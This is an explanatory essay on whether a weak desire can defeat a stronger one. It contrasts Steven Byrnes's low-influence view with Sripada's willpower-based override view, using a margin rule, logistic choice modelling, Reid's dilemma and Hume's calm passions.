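# Can a weak desire defeat a stronger one? Two accounts of how weak motives influence behaviour

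## What are the two pictures of a weak desire?

Desires differ in strength. A thirsty walker may want water badly and want to see the view from the next hill only a little, and if she can't have both, we would expect her to go for the water. A desire's motivational strength is how strongly it inclines a person to act at a given moment, and a weak desire has little of it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a weak desire can do when it conflicts with a stronger one. Some hold that the stronger desire always prevails, so people act on a weak desire only when almost nothing else is at stake. Others hold that people can act on the weaker of two desires, for instance when they resist a temptation by willpower. Both sides say that one desire "defeats" another when the person acts on the first and not the second.

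Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about how the brain produces motives, gives an everyday example of a weak desire. When he sits down, he likes to put his legs up, other things being equal. He would not walk across a room to get a footstool, and he does not think about the matter at all. He puts his legs up if doing so is easy and has essentially no downside, and the desire has no other effect on what he does. In his model, a weak desire has "very little influence on my thoughts and behaviors". He writes that weak desires do not fight heroic battles against stronger ones and win.

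This is the low-influence picture, on which a weak desire never defeats a stronger one and matters only when the other considerations nearly balance. The footstool is the limiting case, where the slightest preference is enough because no effort weighs against it. On the rival override picture, a desire that is weaker at the moment of choice can still defeat a stronger one.

### The exchange between Byrnes and MaxRa

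Byrnes gave the example in the comments on his forum post about "base" and "honorable" motivations. He thinks that both kinds depend on the approval of the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. The post criticizes a popular story in which the brainstem produces desires for food and rest, while the neocortex, the outer layer that does much of the planning, produces desires for health and good conduct that have to compete with them. Byrnes attributes the apparent conflict to how people frame their plans and search for better ones.

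A reader called MaxRa suggested another reason why honourable motives seem to be at a disadvantage. Some desires may weigh more because food, sex, warmth and safety matter more to survival and reproduction than honesty or care for people outside the family. Byrnes objected that social motives are powerful too, because human beings depend heavily on allies and on the good opinion of others. He added that it would be odd if one desire always outweighed another. People sometimes choose food over water and sometimes water over food, depending on the state of their bodies and how much of each they would get. Similarly, a thirsty man would not normally stab his friend for a drink, but he might if he were desperately thirsty.

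MaxRa agreed that there was no strict hierarchy and claimed only that less honourable desires have, on average, more power over the "default", the plan a person starts from. People can then improve on the default by looking for compromises, which more often make room for the honourable desires.

Byrnes answered with the example of Alice, who can do something that advances a friendship or something that would relieve her mild hunger, and chooses the friendship. Byrnes would simply say that her desire to advance the friendship was stronger at that moment. MaxRa had also asked whether depriving someone of chances to show gratitude could drive him to stab a friend, as depriving him of air perhaps could. Byrnes granted that the strongest possible air hunger might exceed the strongest possible social desire, though he had doubts, since some people do not betray their friends even under torture.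 He thought the comparison was irrelevant because each desire varies in strength across situations, and a decision depends on how strong the desires are when the person makes it.

MaxRa replied that this almost captured the original thought, adding only that the averages within those ranges also differ, and then gave an example. Someone comes home tired and wants most of all to rest. The best plan for that is lying in bed in front of the television. A desire to feel productive changes the plan to lying on the couch with a book, and a desire to be social makes it a book that the person's mother gave as a present. The weaker desires determine how the person rests, but the person is still lying down, and the desire for rest is still almost fully satisfied. No weaker desire has defeated a stronger one here, and MaxRa did not claim that one had. By the end the two were close to agreement.

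Byrnes infers which of Alice's desires was stronger from what she went on to do. This step needs its own defence, because someone who always reasons this way will never find a choice that counts against their view. The footstool example is different. We can tell that desire is weak from how little it would take to put Byrnes off, and we can ask how much it would take without first knowing which of two desires prevailed.

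### Desires as dispositions, and the Law of Desire

The usual philosophical account of desire allows for Byrnes to have a desire that he never thinks about and seldom acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but is out of mangoes and unwilling to go shopping. She is not trying to get one, but she would if it were more convenient. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The mention of belief excludes mere tics, such as a tendency to stutter, which a woman can have without wanting to stutter.

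A disposition can exist even when nothing triggers it, as a vase is fragile while it stands safely on a shelf. Dispositions also come in degrees, and Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, explains the strength of desires in this way. One desire may incline a person to act more than another does, just as one vase is more fragile than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a person believes that she could satisfy either of two desires by different actions, but not both, the stronger desire is the one she is disposed to act on in that situation, all else being equal.

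An idle desire need not be weak. The same entry describes Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months before he gets them, though the desire stays at the back of his mind for most of that time. Philosophers call this a standing desire, as opposed to an occurrent one, which is active in the person's mind at the moment. Ben's desire might still be strong enough to make him cross town when the shop has the skates, whereas Byrnes's is too weak to make Byrnes cross the room.

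This understanding of strength leads easily to the principle that philosophers call the Law of Desire. Under this law, a person who wants to do one action more than any other, and believes she is free to do it, will do it if she does anything intentionally at all. These conditions exclude cases that nobody would count against the law, such as a prisoner who most wants to leave but believes the door is locked, or a guest who most wants to speak but faints. Several desires may contribute to wanting to perform an action, so a weak desire can make the difference by adding to others. But if the law holds, a weak desire cannot defeat a stronger motive for doing something else. Byrnes's verdict on Alice follows the same pattern.

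In *An Argument for the Law of Desire*, Barnes (2019) notes that philosophers have struggled to state a version of the law that avoids counterexamples, and that some reject it outright. He adds that its supporters had not tried to give an argument for it, and he tries to provide one. He thinks the question is important because, if people always act on their strongest motive for acting now, then, given the motives they have, they are much less able to do otherwise than they may suppose.

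### The dieter and the dessert

Sripada introduces the problem with Sally, who is on a diet and out to dinner with friends when the dessert cart arrives. She finds that she most wants a slice of the key lime pie. Suppose she refuses it. Most people would see nothing odd in saying that she wanted the pie more than she wanted to keep to her diet, that this was true the whole time the cart was there, and that she turned the pie down by an effort of will. Defenders of the override picture take this account at face value.

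People who think a weaker desire can defeat a stronger one do not have to think this happens often. Something besides the two desires must help the weaker one win, since it would be a contradiction to say that the weaker desire pushed harder. For Sripada, this is willpower, an action that only the deliberative part of a divided mind can start.

Psychologists often describe self-control in similar terms. Goschke and Job (2023), in *The Willpower Paradox*, define it as the ability to override current desires and keep behaviour in line with long-term goals. They say a key assumption is that people need self-control when short-term desires are "transiently stronger" than those goals, and would otherwise give in. In the usual examples of override, then, the weaker desire is a serious commitment that is briefly outweighed. Sally may have kept to her diet for months and care about it a great deal,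 even though she wants the pie more for a few minutes. Byrnes's footstool example instead involves a desire that almost anything would outweigh.

On the low-influence picture, Sally refused the pie because, at that moment, she wanted to keep to her diet more than she wanted the pie. Either she had wanted this more all along, and the pie only seemed to be what she wanted most, or her desire for the pie became the weaker one while she was looking at the cart. Her friends at the table would see the same thing in each case. Her sense of having made an effort does not obviously decide the question either, since acting on the stronger of two desires may be hard when the other is nearly as strong.

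### Three senses of "weak"

A desire may be usually weak, weakly felt, or weak at the moment. Some apparent conflicts between the two pictures disappear once it is clear which sense is meant.

MaxRa meant typical strength, and lists expressing gratitude among the desires that have less power than hunger on average. Suppose a man's desire to express gratitude is weak on most days. One evening a parcel arrives from an old teacher, and he writes three pages of thanks while his dinner goes cold. A typically weak desire has defeated a typically strong one. Both pictures are consistent with this, because the wish to thank the teacher may have been the stronger desire that evening.

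It is more confusing when a person's disposition to act varies but the desire seems to stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an adult's disposition to act for the good of a child may be stronger in a good mood than in a low one, and stronger when wide awake than when very sleepy, although it seems unlikely that the adult wants the child's welfare any less when sleepy. Some philosophers will therefore use "strength" only for what stays constant, and can then say that a sleepy father who stays in bed has acted on the weaker of his desires. Byrnes could accept this without changing his claim, which is about how strongly each desire inclines the father to act that morning.

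Felt intensity, which is how vivid and agitating a desire is to experience, is different again. Hume, in *Of the causes of the violent passions*, observed that passions do not influence the will in proportion to their violence. Once a passion has become a settled principle of action, it commonly produces no agitation, because everything else has given way to it, so we must "distinguish betwixt a calm and a weak passion". Suppose a bookkeeper who has been honest for thirty years finds that a client has paid twice. The thought of the money makes her heart beat faster, but she sends it back, feeling little about honesty. Her desire to be honest influenced her strongly even though she barely felt it, and on both pictures she acted on the stronger desire. Readers of Hume differ over what calmness is. *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul* argues that a violent passion is one that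 disrupts a person's customary ways of thinking, and denies that calm passions are simply the unfelt ones. On either reading, a passion may have great influence without causing much disturbance.

This affects how far to trust Sally when she reports that she wanted the pie most, since she may be reporting what was most vivid. Hume also noticed that the same good causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote. The pie is on the cart and the benefits of the diet are months away, so we would expect her desire for the pie to be more agitating, whichever desire is stronger. In a similar case from Byrnes, someone thinking of going to a party remembers at once that a former partner may be there, but can easily overlook the reasons for going, which may be stronger. Sally's report is still useful, though. Hume thought that anyone who wants to push a man to act will usually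 do better to work on his violent passions than on his calm ones, and if he was right, agitation is at least some evidence of strength.

There may be more senses than these. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* (2025) counts a desire's persistence and how often it recurs among the dimensions of its strength, and argues that no dimension is intrinsically privileged. If so, there may be no single answer to which of Sally's desires is stronger overall. The dispute between the two pictures does not need one, because it concerns only desires that are weak at the time of action. Suppose that when Sally answers the waiter, her desire for the pie inclines her to act more strongly than her desire to keep to the diet does, and she says no. This cannot happen on the low-influence picture, but Sripada maintains that it can, and he describes a Monday on which Sally most wants the pie but blocks that desire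 by willpower.

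## How does a weak desire affect behaviour if it never beats a stronger one?

Suppose the low-influence picture is right, and nobody ever acts on a desire that a stronger one opposes. A weak desire must still sometimes affect what people do, or there would be little reason to say that anyone has it. Byrnes, for example, puts his legs up when a stool is within reach. How often such a desire changes a choice depends on how closely the person's other considerations balance.

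### Weaker dispositions show in fewer circumstances

The simplest philosophical account of a disposition links it to a single conditional. On this account, a vase is fragile if it would break when struck. But a conditional is either true or false of a vase, so it cannot explain how one vase is more fragile than another. *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) lists such comparisons among five problems for conditional accounts.

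Manley and Wasserman propose using many conditionals instead of one. As Vetter explains in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, there are countless specific ways to drop a thing, for instance from exactly one metre, through air of a certain density, onto a surface of a certain hardness. A thing is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of these cases, so a single odd case matters little. They imagine a very sturdy concrete block that shatters only if it lands on one corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. Nobody would call the block fragile, and a crystal glass is still fragile even if it would survive one peculiar fall.

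This view easily accounts for comparisons. Vetter (2013) explains in *Multi-track dispositions* that, on this view, one thing is more fragile than another if more of the specific conditionals are true of it. She adds that a less fragile glass generally breaks only under a greater force.

The same idea applies to desires, if they too are dispositions. Cases differ in how much counts against acting on the desire. A woman with a strong desire to put her legs up would do so with a stool beside her or across the room, and perhaps even at a formal dinner. Byrnes would do so only with the stool beside him. He would act on his weaker desire in fewer circumstances, and only when almost nothing counts against it.

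A strong desire, too, may rarely affect behaviour if strong motives always oppose it. An exile may want very much to go home but never set out, because the police would arrest her at the border.

There are infinitely many specific conditionals, as Vetter notes, so we cannot simply count them. We need to decide how much weight to give each range of cases. For desires, one natural choice is to weight cases by how often they come up in the person's life.

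### The margin rule

Suppose a woman must choose between A and B, and has a desire of strength w for something that only A offers. Let m be the margin by which all her other considerations together favour B. If they favour A, m is negative. She chooses whichever option has more in its favour.

Without the desire, she would choose B whenever m was above 0. The desire adds w to the case for A, so she now chooses B only when m is above w. The desire therefore changes her choice only when m is between 0 and w. Below 0 she would have chosen A anyway, and above w she still chooses B. If m is exactly 0, the desire breaks a tie.

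Suppose w is 1 and m is spread evenly from -50 to 50 across her choices. The desire changes her choice only when m is between 0 and 1, which is a hundredth of the range, so it changes one choice in a hundred. A desire of strength 10 would change ten in a hundred, and one of strength 50 would change fifty. Those fifty are all the choices in which her other considerations favoured B, so a stronger desire would change no more.

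With the weak desire, she chooses A 51 times out of 100, and without it she would choose A 50 times. So about half the time, she gets what she weakly wants for reasons unrelated to wanting it. This makes weak desires hard to detect from outside. An observer who knew that the rate without the desire was 50 per cent would need to watch about ten thousand choices to tell 51 per cent from 50 with reasonable confidence. When the desire does change her choice, she gives up little, less than one unit of everything else she cares about.

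The figure of one in a hundred depends on the even spread, which is assumed for convenience. If m ranged only from -2 to 2, the same desire would change one choice in four. If closely balanced choices were the most common, and the frequency of choices fell steadily to zero at m = -50 and m = 50, it would change about two in a hundred. It would change none for someone who faced only lopsided choices. Whatever the spread, m must lie between 0 and w for the desire to change a choice.

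The rule also explains why weak desires tend to affect how people do something more than whether they do it. MaxRa's tired person could rest in bed with the television or on the couch with a book. Both plans satisfy the desire for rest almost equally, so a modest desire to feel productive is enough to make the person choose the book. That desire would be far too weak to make them choose a plan that involved no rest.

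### When weak desires add up

A man wants to stay at home on a wet Saturday, and this desire has a strength of 10. If he went into town, he could return a library book, buy bread, get some air and visit his aunt, and his desire to do each of these has a strength of 3. Together these four weak desires have a strength of 12, so he goes, even though his desire to stay at home is more than three times as strong as any one of them.

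The margin rule holds here too. The other three errands give him 9 units of reason to go, so without the desire for bread, his reasons favour staying at home by 1. The desire for bread adds 3 units, which is more than that margin, so it changes his choice. If he had bread in the cupboard, he would stay in. The same is true of each of the other errands.

Suppose he also wants to post a parcel, again with a strength of 3. The total is now 15, and he would still go if any one of the five errands dropped out, but not if all five did. Similarly, no single vote decides a motion that passes by a large majority. So a desire can contribute to a choice even when the choice would have been the same without it.

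The example does not support the override picture. It would do so only if the man went into town even though his total motivation to go was weaker than his motivation to stay. But he most wants to go, and he goes, as the Law of Desire predicts.

We can add the strengths like this only if the desires are reasonably independent. If he wanted both air and exercise because each would improve his sleep, adding their full strengths would count part of his motivation twice.

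### Choices with a random element

Real people are less consistent than this. Someone may choose the cheese sandwich on Monday and the ham on Tuesday with no change in her circumstances that anyone could point to. A common way to model such variation is the logistic choice rule:

P = 1/(1 + exp(-(v1 - v2)/T))

P is the probability that a person chooses option 1, v1 and v2 are the total strengths of her motivation for the two options, and T sets how random her choice is. When T is close to 0, she almost always chooses the option she is more motivated to take, and the margin rule holds as stated. When T is very large, she chooses each option about half the time.

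Suppose option 1 is 2 units worse than option 2, and T is 1. Then P is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or about 0.12, so she still chooses the worse option about 12 per cent of the time. Her chance of doing so falls quickly as the gap widens, and rises with T:

| Gap between the options | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| 2 units | 2% | 12% | 27% |
| 5 units | less than 0.01% | 0.7% | 8% |

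When choice is partly random, a desire can affect it even if the margin is outside the limits of the margin rule. With T at 1, a desire of strength 1 raises the chance of choosing an option that was 2 units behind from 12 to 27 per cent, although a margin of 2 is outside the range from 0 to 1. For an option that was 10 units behind, the chance rises only from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 8,000. Averaged over margins from -50 to 50, the desire still changes about one choice in a hundred, because it gains as much influence outside the old limits as it loses inside them.

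Whether the person overrides a stronger desire in those 12 per cent of cases depends on where the randomness comes in. Perhaps v1 and v2 are only averages, and the actual strengths fluctuate from moment to moment. We can derive the logistic rule exactly from an assumption of this kind if we add an independent random amount, with a suitable distribution, to each option's strength and assume the person chooses the option with the larger total. In that case, whenever she chose the usually weaker option, her desire for it was stronger at that moment, so no weaker desire defeated a stronger one.

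Or perhaps the strengths of her desires stay fixed, and chance affects which one she acts on. Then the desire that is weaker at the moment of choice does sometimes win. The two possibilities can produce exactly the same frequencies, so we could not tell which was right by counting her choices.

Willpower is supposed to help the desire that the person backs, so even a random win of this second sort is not what defenders of the override picture have in mind. Chance would let a weaker desire for dessert win as often as an equally weak desire to diet. If Sally most wanted to keep to her diet and her desire for pie was 2 units weaker, she would still eat the pie on 12 evenings in a hundred, and nobody would credit her with an effort of will.

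A defender of the low-influence picture might allow for chance by drawing on Vetter's criticism of Manley and Wasserman. She describes an object that has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in every specific case of dropping. The object is surely fragile, but it is not strictly true in any of these cases that it would break, because it might not. Manley and Wasserman's formula therefore seems to imply that it is not fragile at all. They suggest saying that such an object "would probably" break. Vetter replies that, on one reading, this turns fragility into a disposition to have a high chance of breaking. She prefers to specify each case so fully that it includes everything that happens, including whether the object breaks, and then to take the proportion of cases in which it does.

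Applied to desires, this means that the stronger of two is the one the person would act on in more of the ways the situation could unfold. She might still occasionally act on the weaker one. The claim that a weak desire never wins would have to be revised to "it seldom wins, and almost never when the other desire is much stronger".

### One plan under several descriptions

Byrnes believes that the strength of a desire depends on what the person is thinking about, which is how he explains why weak motives often appear to win. In his model, the neocortex brings up one thought or small plan after another, perhaps five a second, and the brainstem returns a reward for each. If a new plan scores better than the current one, the person adopts it. Otherwise, it drops out of mind. Byrnes points to evidence that primates consider options at least partly one at a time, but he calls it a "hunch" that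 all vertebrates do so.

Because the brainstem scores the thought, the same action can score differently depending on how a person thinks about it. In Byrnes's example, the thought of going to the gym is unattractive, the thought of being healthy is attractive, and the thought of going to the gym and so being healthy is slightly attractive. He gives no numbers, but if the exertion scored -4 and health scored +5, the two together would score +1. A woman who thinks only about the exertion stays on the couch, but she goes once she remembers her health. In Byrnes's model, her wish to be healthy was stronger than her wish to rest as soon as she thought of it, though it may look as if the weaker wish won.

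Adding the scores is a simplification. Byrnes uses "valence" to mean how motivating or demotivating a thought is. In June 2026 he added a note to an earlier post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that some of its discussion, including the part on linearity, is really about a "valence guess". The guess is often the same as the actual valence, but not when a real reward is present.

Now suppose the woman is tired and the exertion scores -8. The combined plan scores -3, so she stays on the couch. She still finds the thought of being healthy attractive, so she keeps looking for a plan that includes it. She might look for a way to get healthy on the couch, or try to make the gym more appealing by thinking about keeping her commitments or impressing her friends with her stomach muscles. Any addition worth more than 3 units would get her to the gym, just as the extra errands got the man into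 town. In Byrnes's version, the additions are not enough, and he notices that he is still sitting on the couch. He thinks people have this kind of fruitless search in mind when they say that their higher self wants to exercise and their lower self won't let them.

People seem to search much harder for ways to get to the gym than for ways to stay at home. Byrnes explains this by saying that a search brings up other thoughts, which can end it. Suppose someone hurrying to an appointment wonders whether there is time to stop for candy. To look for a way to fit it in, she has to keep the candy in mind, which reminds her of a promise she made to herself and of how her trousers fit. The search becomes unpleasant and stops within a fraction of a second. A search for a way to be healthy brings up mostly pleasant thoughts, so it can go on until it succeeds or she gives up in frustration. People therefore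 remember long struggles to carry out honourable plans and very few to get candy. If Byrnes is right, the memory of a struggle is poor evidence that the honourable motive was the weaker one.

Joining plans to attractive thoughts also makes those thoughts less attractive. When the woman links the gym to her health, the gym becomes more appealing, but health becomes less so, because she learns to associate it with exertion. Byrnes thinks this is why nobody can get through five hundred unpleasant tasks by attaching the thought of keeping commitments to each in turn. Every task makes that thought a little less attractive, until it can no longer motivate anything. One of his readers noticed a similar effect with music. A song he liked made studying easier for a while, but the song gradually became less enjoyable and could even become unpleasant.

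Byrnes's proposals that the search stops itself and that attractive thoughts wear out are both conjectures, which he supports with everyday examples and general ideas about how brains learn. Introspection does not clearly support his account either, since the blogger Scott Alexander has objected that resisting an itch does not feel like looking for new descriptions of a plan.

### Why some motives feel like urges

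People tend to say they want to exercise but have an urge to stay on the couch, as if the urge came from somewhere else. A motive is ego-syntonic if the person identifies with it and ego-dystonic if it feels alien. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), the last post in a series on how people picture their own minds, Byrnes tries to explain this difference without assuming an inner self that does the wanting.

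Byrnes's explanation relies on the difference between thinking about a thing and thinking about oneself in relation to it. A man lying in bed can think about how soft the pillow is. He can also think about himself getting up and catching his train, which Byrnes calls a self-reflective thought. For any goal G, Byrnes writes S(G) for the thought of oneself pursuing or achieving it. If S(G) is attractive, the person feels that he wants G. If G is attractive and S(G) is not, he feels an urge. A woman trying to give up smoking may like the thought of a cigarette and dislike the thought of herself smoking one.

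In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes wrote that people often divide their motives into desires, which they identify with, and urges, which they don't, in the way that maximizes their self-esteem. He used to attribute this to motivated reasoning, but now thinks people are drawing a fair inference from what they observe. On this view, a student who notices that her mind keeps making plans to be studious, and none to be lazy, has good reason to conclude that she wants to be studious.

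In later writing he traces the pattern to a drive for approval. Thinking about ourselves makes us think of how we look to friends and to people we admire. Someone whose friends admire solitary walks will therefore tend to regard walking as what she really wants and reading in bed as a bad habit. If her friends were bookish, she would tend to do the reverse. Approval does not decide every case. An exhausted man may say that he doesn't care about being his best self and is going to sleep, and he will still think of sleep as what he wants. We also can't tell from this division how strong a motive is, since people can have feeble desires of their own and overwhelming urges.

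People can generally plan better for the motives they identify with, even when those motives start out weaker, because they can use more strategies to support them. The man in bed can motivate himself by promising himself a coffee if he gets to the station early. The smoker could in theory weaken her resolve by driving to a friend's house that smells of smoke, but making that plan would require her to think about herself and her resolution, and the plan would then lose its appeal. Quick plans can avoid this problem. Byrnes describes someone who empties his father's bag, takes the cigarette at the bottom and puts everything back without reflecting on what he is doing.

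A reader objected that urges can also lead to fairly sophisticated planning, and that people often rationalize. A drinker might, for example, keep bottles in three places and have an excuse ready for each. Byrnes allows for exceptions, but expects them to be fast, simple plans. He could also say that the thought of herself drinking was attractive to her while she was hiding the bottles. That may be so, but we would need evidence of what she was thinking at the time other than how well she planned.

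Willpower, on this account, is the simplest of the strategies. The man keeps the thought of himself getting up so firmly in mind that he does not notice how soft the pillow is. To explain why this often fails, Byrnes proposes that people have an innate drive against voluntarily controlling their attention, so a plan becomes less attractive the harder they must concentrate on it. If the thought of getting up adds 5 to the plan's appeal and the effort of concentrating subtracts 3, the plan is still attractive, but on a morning when the effort subtracts 6, he will drop it. If he concentrates less, he may start thinking about the pillow again.

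Byrnes calls this drive a hypothesis. He argues that it would make evolutionary sense because concentration shuts out stray thoughts, which are sometimes useful. He doubts that the brain is saving energy, since the whole brain uses about 20 watts and running uses hundreds. Researchers could in principle look for a brain signal that tracks voluntary attention and makes thoughts less attractive, but he does not think anyone has done the experiment. He last revised the post in July 2026, and his changes that year were only to terminology and links.

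Another difficulty is how the man starts concentrating while he is still enjoying the pillow. If a new plan must score better than the current one, it seems that the plan to concentrate must already be more attractive than staying in bed. Byrnes's model suggests an answer, because he thinks people flip back and forth between contradictory goals. The man could start concentrating during a second or two when he happens to be thinking about the train. The pillow would tempt him more if he thought about it, but he isn't thinking about it at that moment, and concentrating keeps it out of his mind.

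## Is "the strongest desire wins" true by definition?

Alice chose her friendship over food, and Byrnes concluded that the desire she acted on was the stronger one. Had she gone off for a sandwich, he could have concluded just as easily that her hunger was stronger. If "strongest" simply means "the one she acted on", the claim that a weak desire never defeats a stronger one is true whatever Alice does, so we learn nothing about her from it. To learn something, we need a way to find out how strong her desires were that does not depend on which one she acted on.

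### Reid's dilemma

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid raised this objection in *The Liberty of Moral Agents*, one of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). His opponents held that motives necessitate people's actions, and argued that the strongest of several contrary motives must prevail. Reid complained that none of them had explained what "strongest" meant, or given a rule for telling which of two motives was stronger. Sometimes this is easy, as when one bribe is ten times as large as another, but nobody had said how to compare money with fame, or duty with ambition.

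Reid saw only two possibilities. If we measure motives by their success, "the strongest motive wins" means only that the motive that wins is the motive that wins, and nothing follows from that about human freedom. If we measure them in some other way, the claim is no longer true by definition, so we have to check it, and it may turn out to be false.

Reid considered that his opponents might reply that a motive's strength is whatever makes it apt to win, and that we infer this cause from its effect, as we infer from a tilted balance which weight is heavier. He answered that this assumes motives are the only causes of what people do. He compared motives to lawyers pleading before a judge. If the judge finds for one side, it does not follow that its lawyer was the more powerful pleader, because the judge decided the case.

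A long record is better evidence of a lawyer's skill than one verdict, which is poor evidence. If Smith had won nineteen of twenty evenly matched cases before different judges, we would have some reason to attribute his wins to his pleading, and could expect him to win the next case.

Reid then offered two measures of his own. Of two motives that people share with other animals, such as hunger, the stronger is the one that is easier to give way to and takes more effort to resist. Of two motives that appeal to reason, the stronger is the one that duty and real happiness favour. Reid believed that the lower animals always act on the stronger appetite, but that people do not always act on the stronger motive by either measure. When people act wisely, they commonly act on the motive that is weaker by the measure of effort, and when they act foolishly, they always act on the one that is weaker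 by the measure of reason.

Defenders of the low-influence picture can accept what Reid says about reason, because they are talking about what inclines people to act, not what they ought to do. Effort is a more relevant measure, but it has a fault much like the one Reid attacked. Sally found it hard to refuse the pie and would have found eating it easy. If that is all it means for her desire for the pie to be stronger, then anyone who resists a temptation with effort has defeated a stronger desire, and the override picture becomes true by definition instead.

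Reid also thought that people could act with no motive at all. For example, a man who has to pay a shilling may have two hundred that would do equally well, and he hands one over without trouble. If people have this power, Reid argued, it may combine with a weaker motive to counterbalance a stronger one. But the man has no more reason to keep one shilling than another. He may settle such ties by habit or chance and still be unable to overcome a stronger motive. If one of the coins were a guinea, worth twenty-one shillings, we would not expect him to hand it over so easily.

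### Principles that no single case can refute

The philosopher Richard Chappell once accepted that people always act to fulfil their strongest desires, given their beliefs. In a blog post, *Dimensions of Desire* (2008), he rejected this view as "either trivial or false". It is trivial if we measure a desire's strength by its effect on behaviour, and false if we measure it by how strongly people feel the desire or how fully they endorse it on reflection. People sometimes act against the desires they feel most strongly, and sometimes against those they most fully endorse.

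Chappell added that if decisions depend on trivial features of the situation, as seems likely, then desires whose strength is defined by their effects have no stable existence before the act. Suppose Alice would have gone for the sandwich if she had smelled a bakery. Whether her desire for friendship counted as the stronger one would then depend on whether she smelled it. Saying that she acted on the stronger desire would explain her choice no better than a "faculty of sleep" explains why people fall asleep.

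One reader replied that scientists usefully rely on principles that no single observation could refute. When a body does not accelerate as expected from the known forces on it, physicists suppose that another force is acting, which is how they came to propose dark matter. An answer posted below said that the law of motion is not trivial. Physicists keep it because it is better supported than any isolated measurement that seems to conflict with it.

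Physicists can also check for the extra forces they propose. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that place in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Similarly, it is reasonable to suppose that Alice had a strong desire for her friend's company if we can check for that desire in her other behaviour, such as how far she will travel to see this friend.

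### Felt intensity and Hume's calm passions

The most obvious independent measure is how intensely a person feels a desire. When the dessert cart arrives, Sally's desire for the pie is vivid and she hardly feels her desire to keep to the diet. By this measure, she defeats the stronger desire when she refuses the pie.

*Dimensions of Desire Strength* describes several cases in which feeling is a poor guide to how strong a desire is. A psychiatrist may feel intensely attracted to a patient even though her desires to do the right thing and to keep her career are stronger. Someone who crosses the street to buy groceries wants to cross it, but may not feel that desire. Expectations also affect how strong a desire feels. In an experiment that Juliano and Brandon published in 1998, smokers reported more craving when they believed they would soon have a chance to smoke. Sally may likewise feel more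 craving because the pie is within reach.

Hume's distinction between calm and violent passions helps to explain how a desire's strength can differ from how intensely we feel it. *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu 2009) interprets Hume as holding that a vivid image of something we desire intensifies the feeling of desire more than it increases our motivation, though it does both.

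Suppose that Sally's desire for the pie has a motivational strength of 4 before the cart arrives, and that seeing the pie triples the intensity of the feeling but raises the strength only to 6. If her desire to keep to the diet has a strength of 7, she refuses. A calm desire has then defeated a violent one, but the calm desire was also the stronger, so a weak desire has not defeated a stronger one. If her desire to keep to the diet has a strength of only 5, she would have refused while the pie was out of sight, but now she eats it.

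Hume used a story from ancient Athens to show how much vividness can matter. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the other Greeks' ships, which were gathered in a nearby port, but he told the Athenians only that his plan would benefit them greatly. They trusted Aristides's judgement, so they had Themistocles explain the plan to him alone. Aristides reported that it was very advantageous and terribly unjust, and the Athenians voted unanimously against it. A historian took this to show how intensely they desired justice. Hume disagreed, because they had heard of the advantage only in general terms, which are hard to imagine vividly. Sinhababu adds that they might well have decided otherwise if they had been able to picture burning ships and raids on the coast. So even if the Athenians acted on their strongest desire, the vote shows only which desire was strongest when they heard the plan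 described that way.

We might learn more from how people respond to news. On Sinhababu's account, when something we want becomes less likely, we feel displeasure roughly in proportion to the strength of the desire and the size of the change. Suppose the waiter tells Sally, before she has answered, that someone has taken the last slice of pie. If she is mainly disappointed, that is some evidence that her desire for the pie was stronger than her aversion to breaking the diet. If she is mainly relieved, that is some evidence that the aversion was stronger. She has not yet chosen, so we are not inferring the strengths from which desire won.

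This test has faults too. How pleased people are to get something depends partly on how much they expected it. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* also gives the example of a depressed friend who still wants you to do well at work but may feel no joy when he hears about your promotion.

### Attention, prices and causes

Desires also direct attention. In Sinhababu's example, a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie on the table and not the wood grain or the hum of the refrigerator. If we tracked Sally's eyes, we would probably find that she looked longer at the cart than at anything that reminded her of the diet. But she might watch the pie because she was wary of it. And a desire that takes up much of our attention doesn't always incline us to act. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* describes someone who wants a war to stop and keeps thinking about it, but feels no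 inclination to act because she believes nothing she did would make a difference.

The price a person pays in other choices is closer to what the two pictures disagree about, since it shows what a desire can get her to do. We could find out how much Sally will pay for pie when she is not dieting, and how much she will pay for the diet when there is no pie. Researchers use a similar method when they make animals work for food. If Sally pays more for the diet, then by this measure she acts on the stronger desire when she refuses the pie. The weakness of this method is that desires change, so the price she paid on Tuesday after a large lunch may not reflect how much she wants the pie on Friday evening with the cart beside her.

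A more ambitious approach looks for the cause of the inclination. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* roughly adopts the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that motivational strength is a causal power of the desire, or of the physical state that realizes it. This power contributes to the person's attempts to do what she desires. If lightning strikes a man and leaves him permanently unable to attempt anything, there is still a fact about which of his desires was stronger at that moment, although none of them will ever win.

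This answers the first half of Reid's dilemma, because strength is no longer the same as success. Defenders of the override picture can accept it too, and Sripada also thinks of strength as a power to cause action. But we still need a way to measure that power. An engineer can tell from a vase's structure that it is fragile without dropping it, but only because people have broken vases with that structure before. Similarly, to measure the strength of Sally's desires from her brain, a neuroscientist would first have to learn which signals went with which choices. This is not circular if the neuroscientist then uses the signals to predict choices that Sally has not yet made. If the signal for the pie were reliably the larger one and Sally still refused, we would have evidence for the override picture.

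One candidate for such a signal comes from the reward theory of desire, which Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly defend. On this theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward in the sense that matters for learning, and to desire it strongly is to treat it as a large reward. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* accepts this as one kind of strength but denies that it is the only one. A signal that shows how much Sally would learn from eating the pie may not show how strongly she is inclined to eat it this evening.

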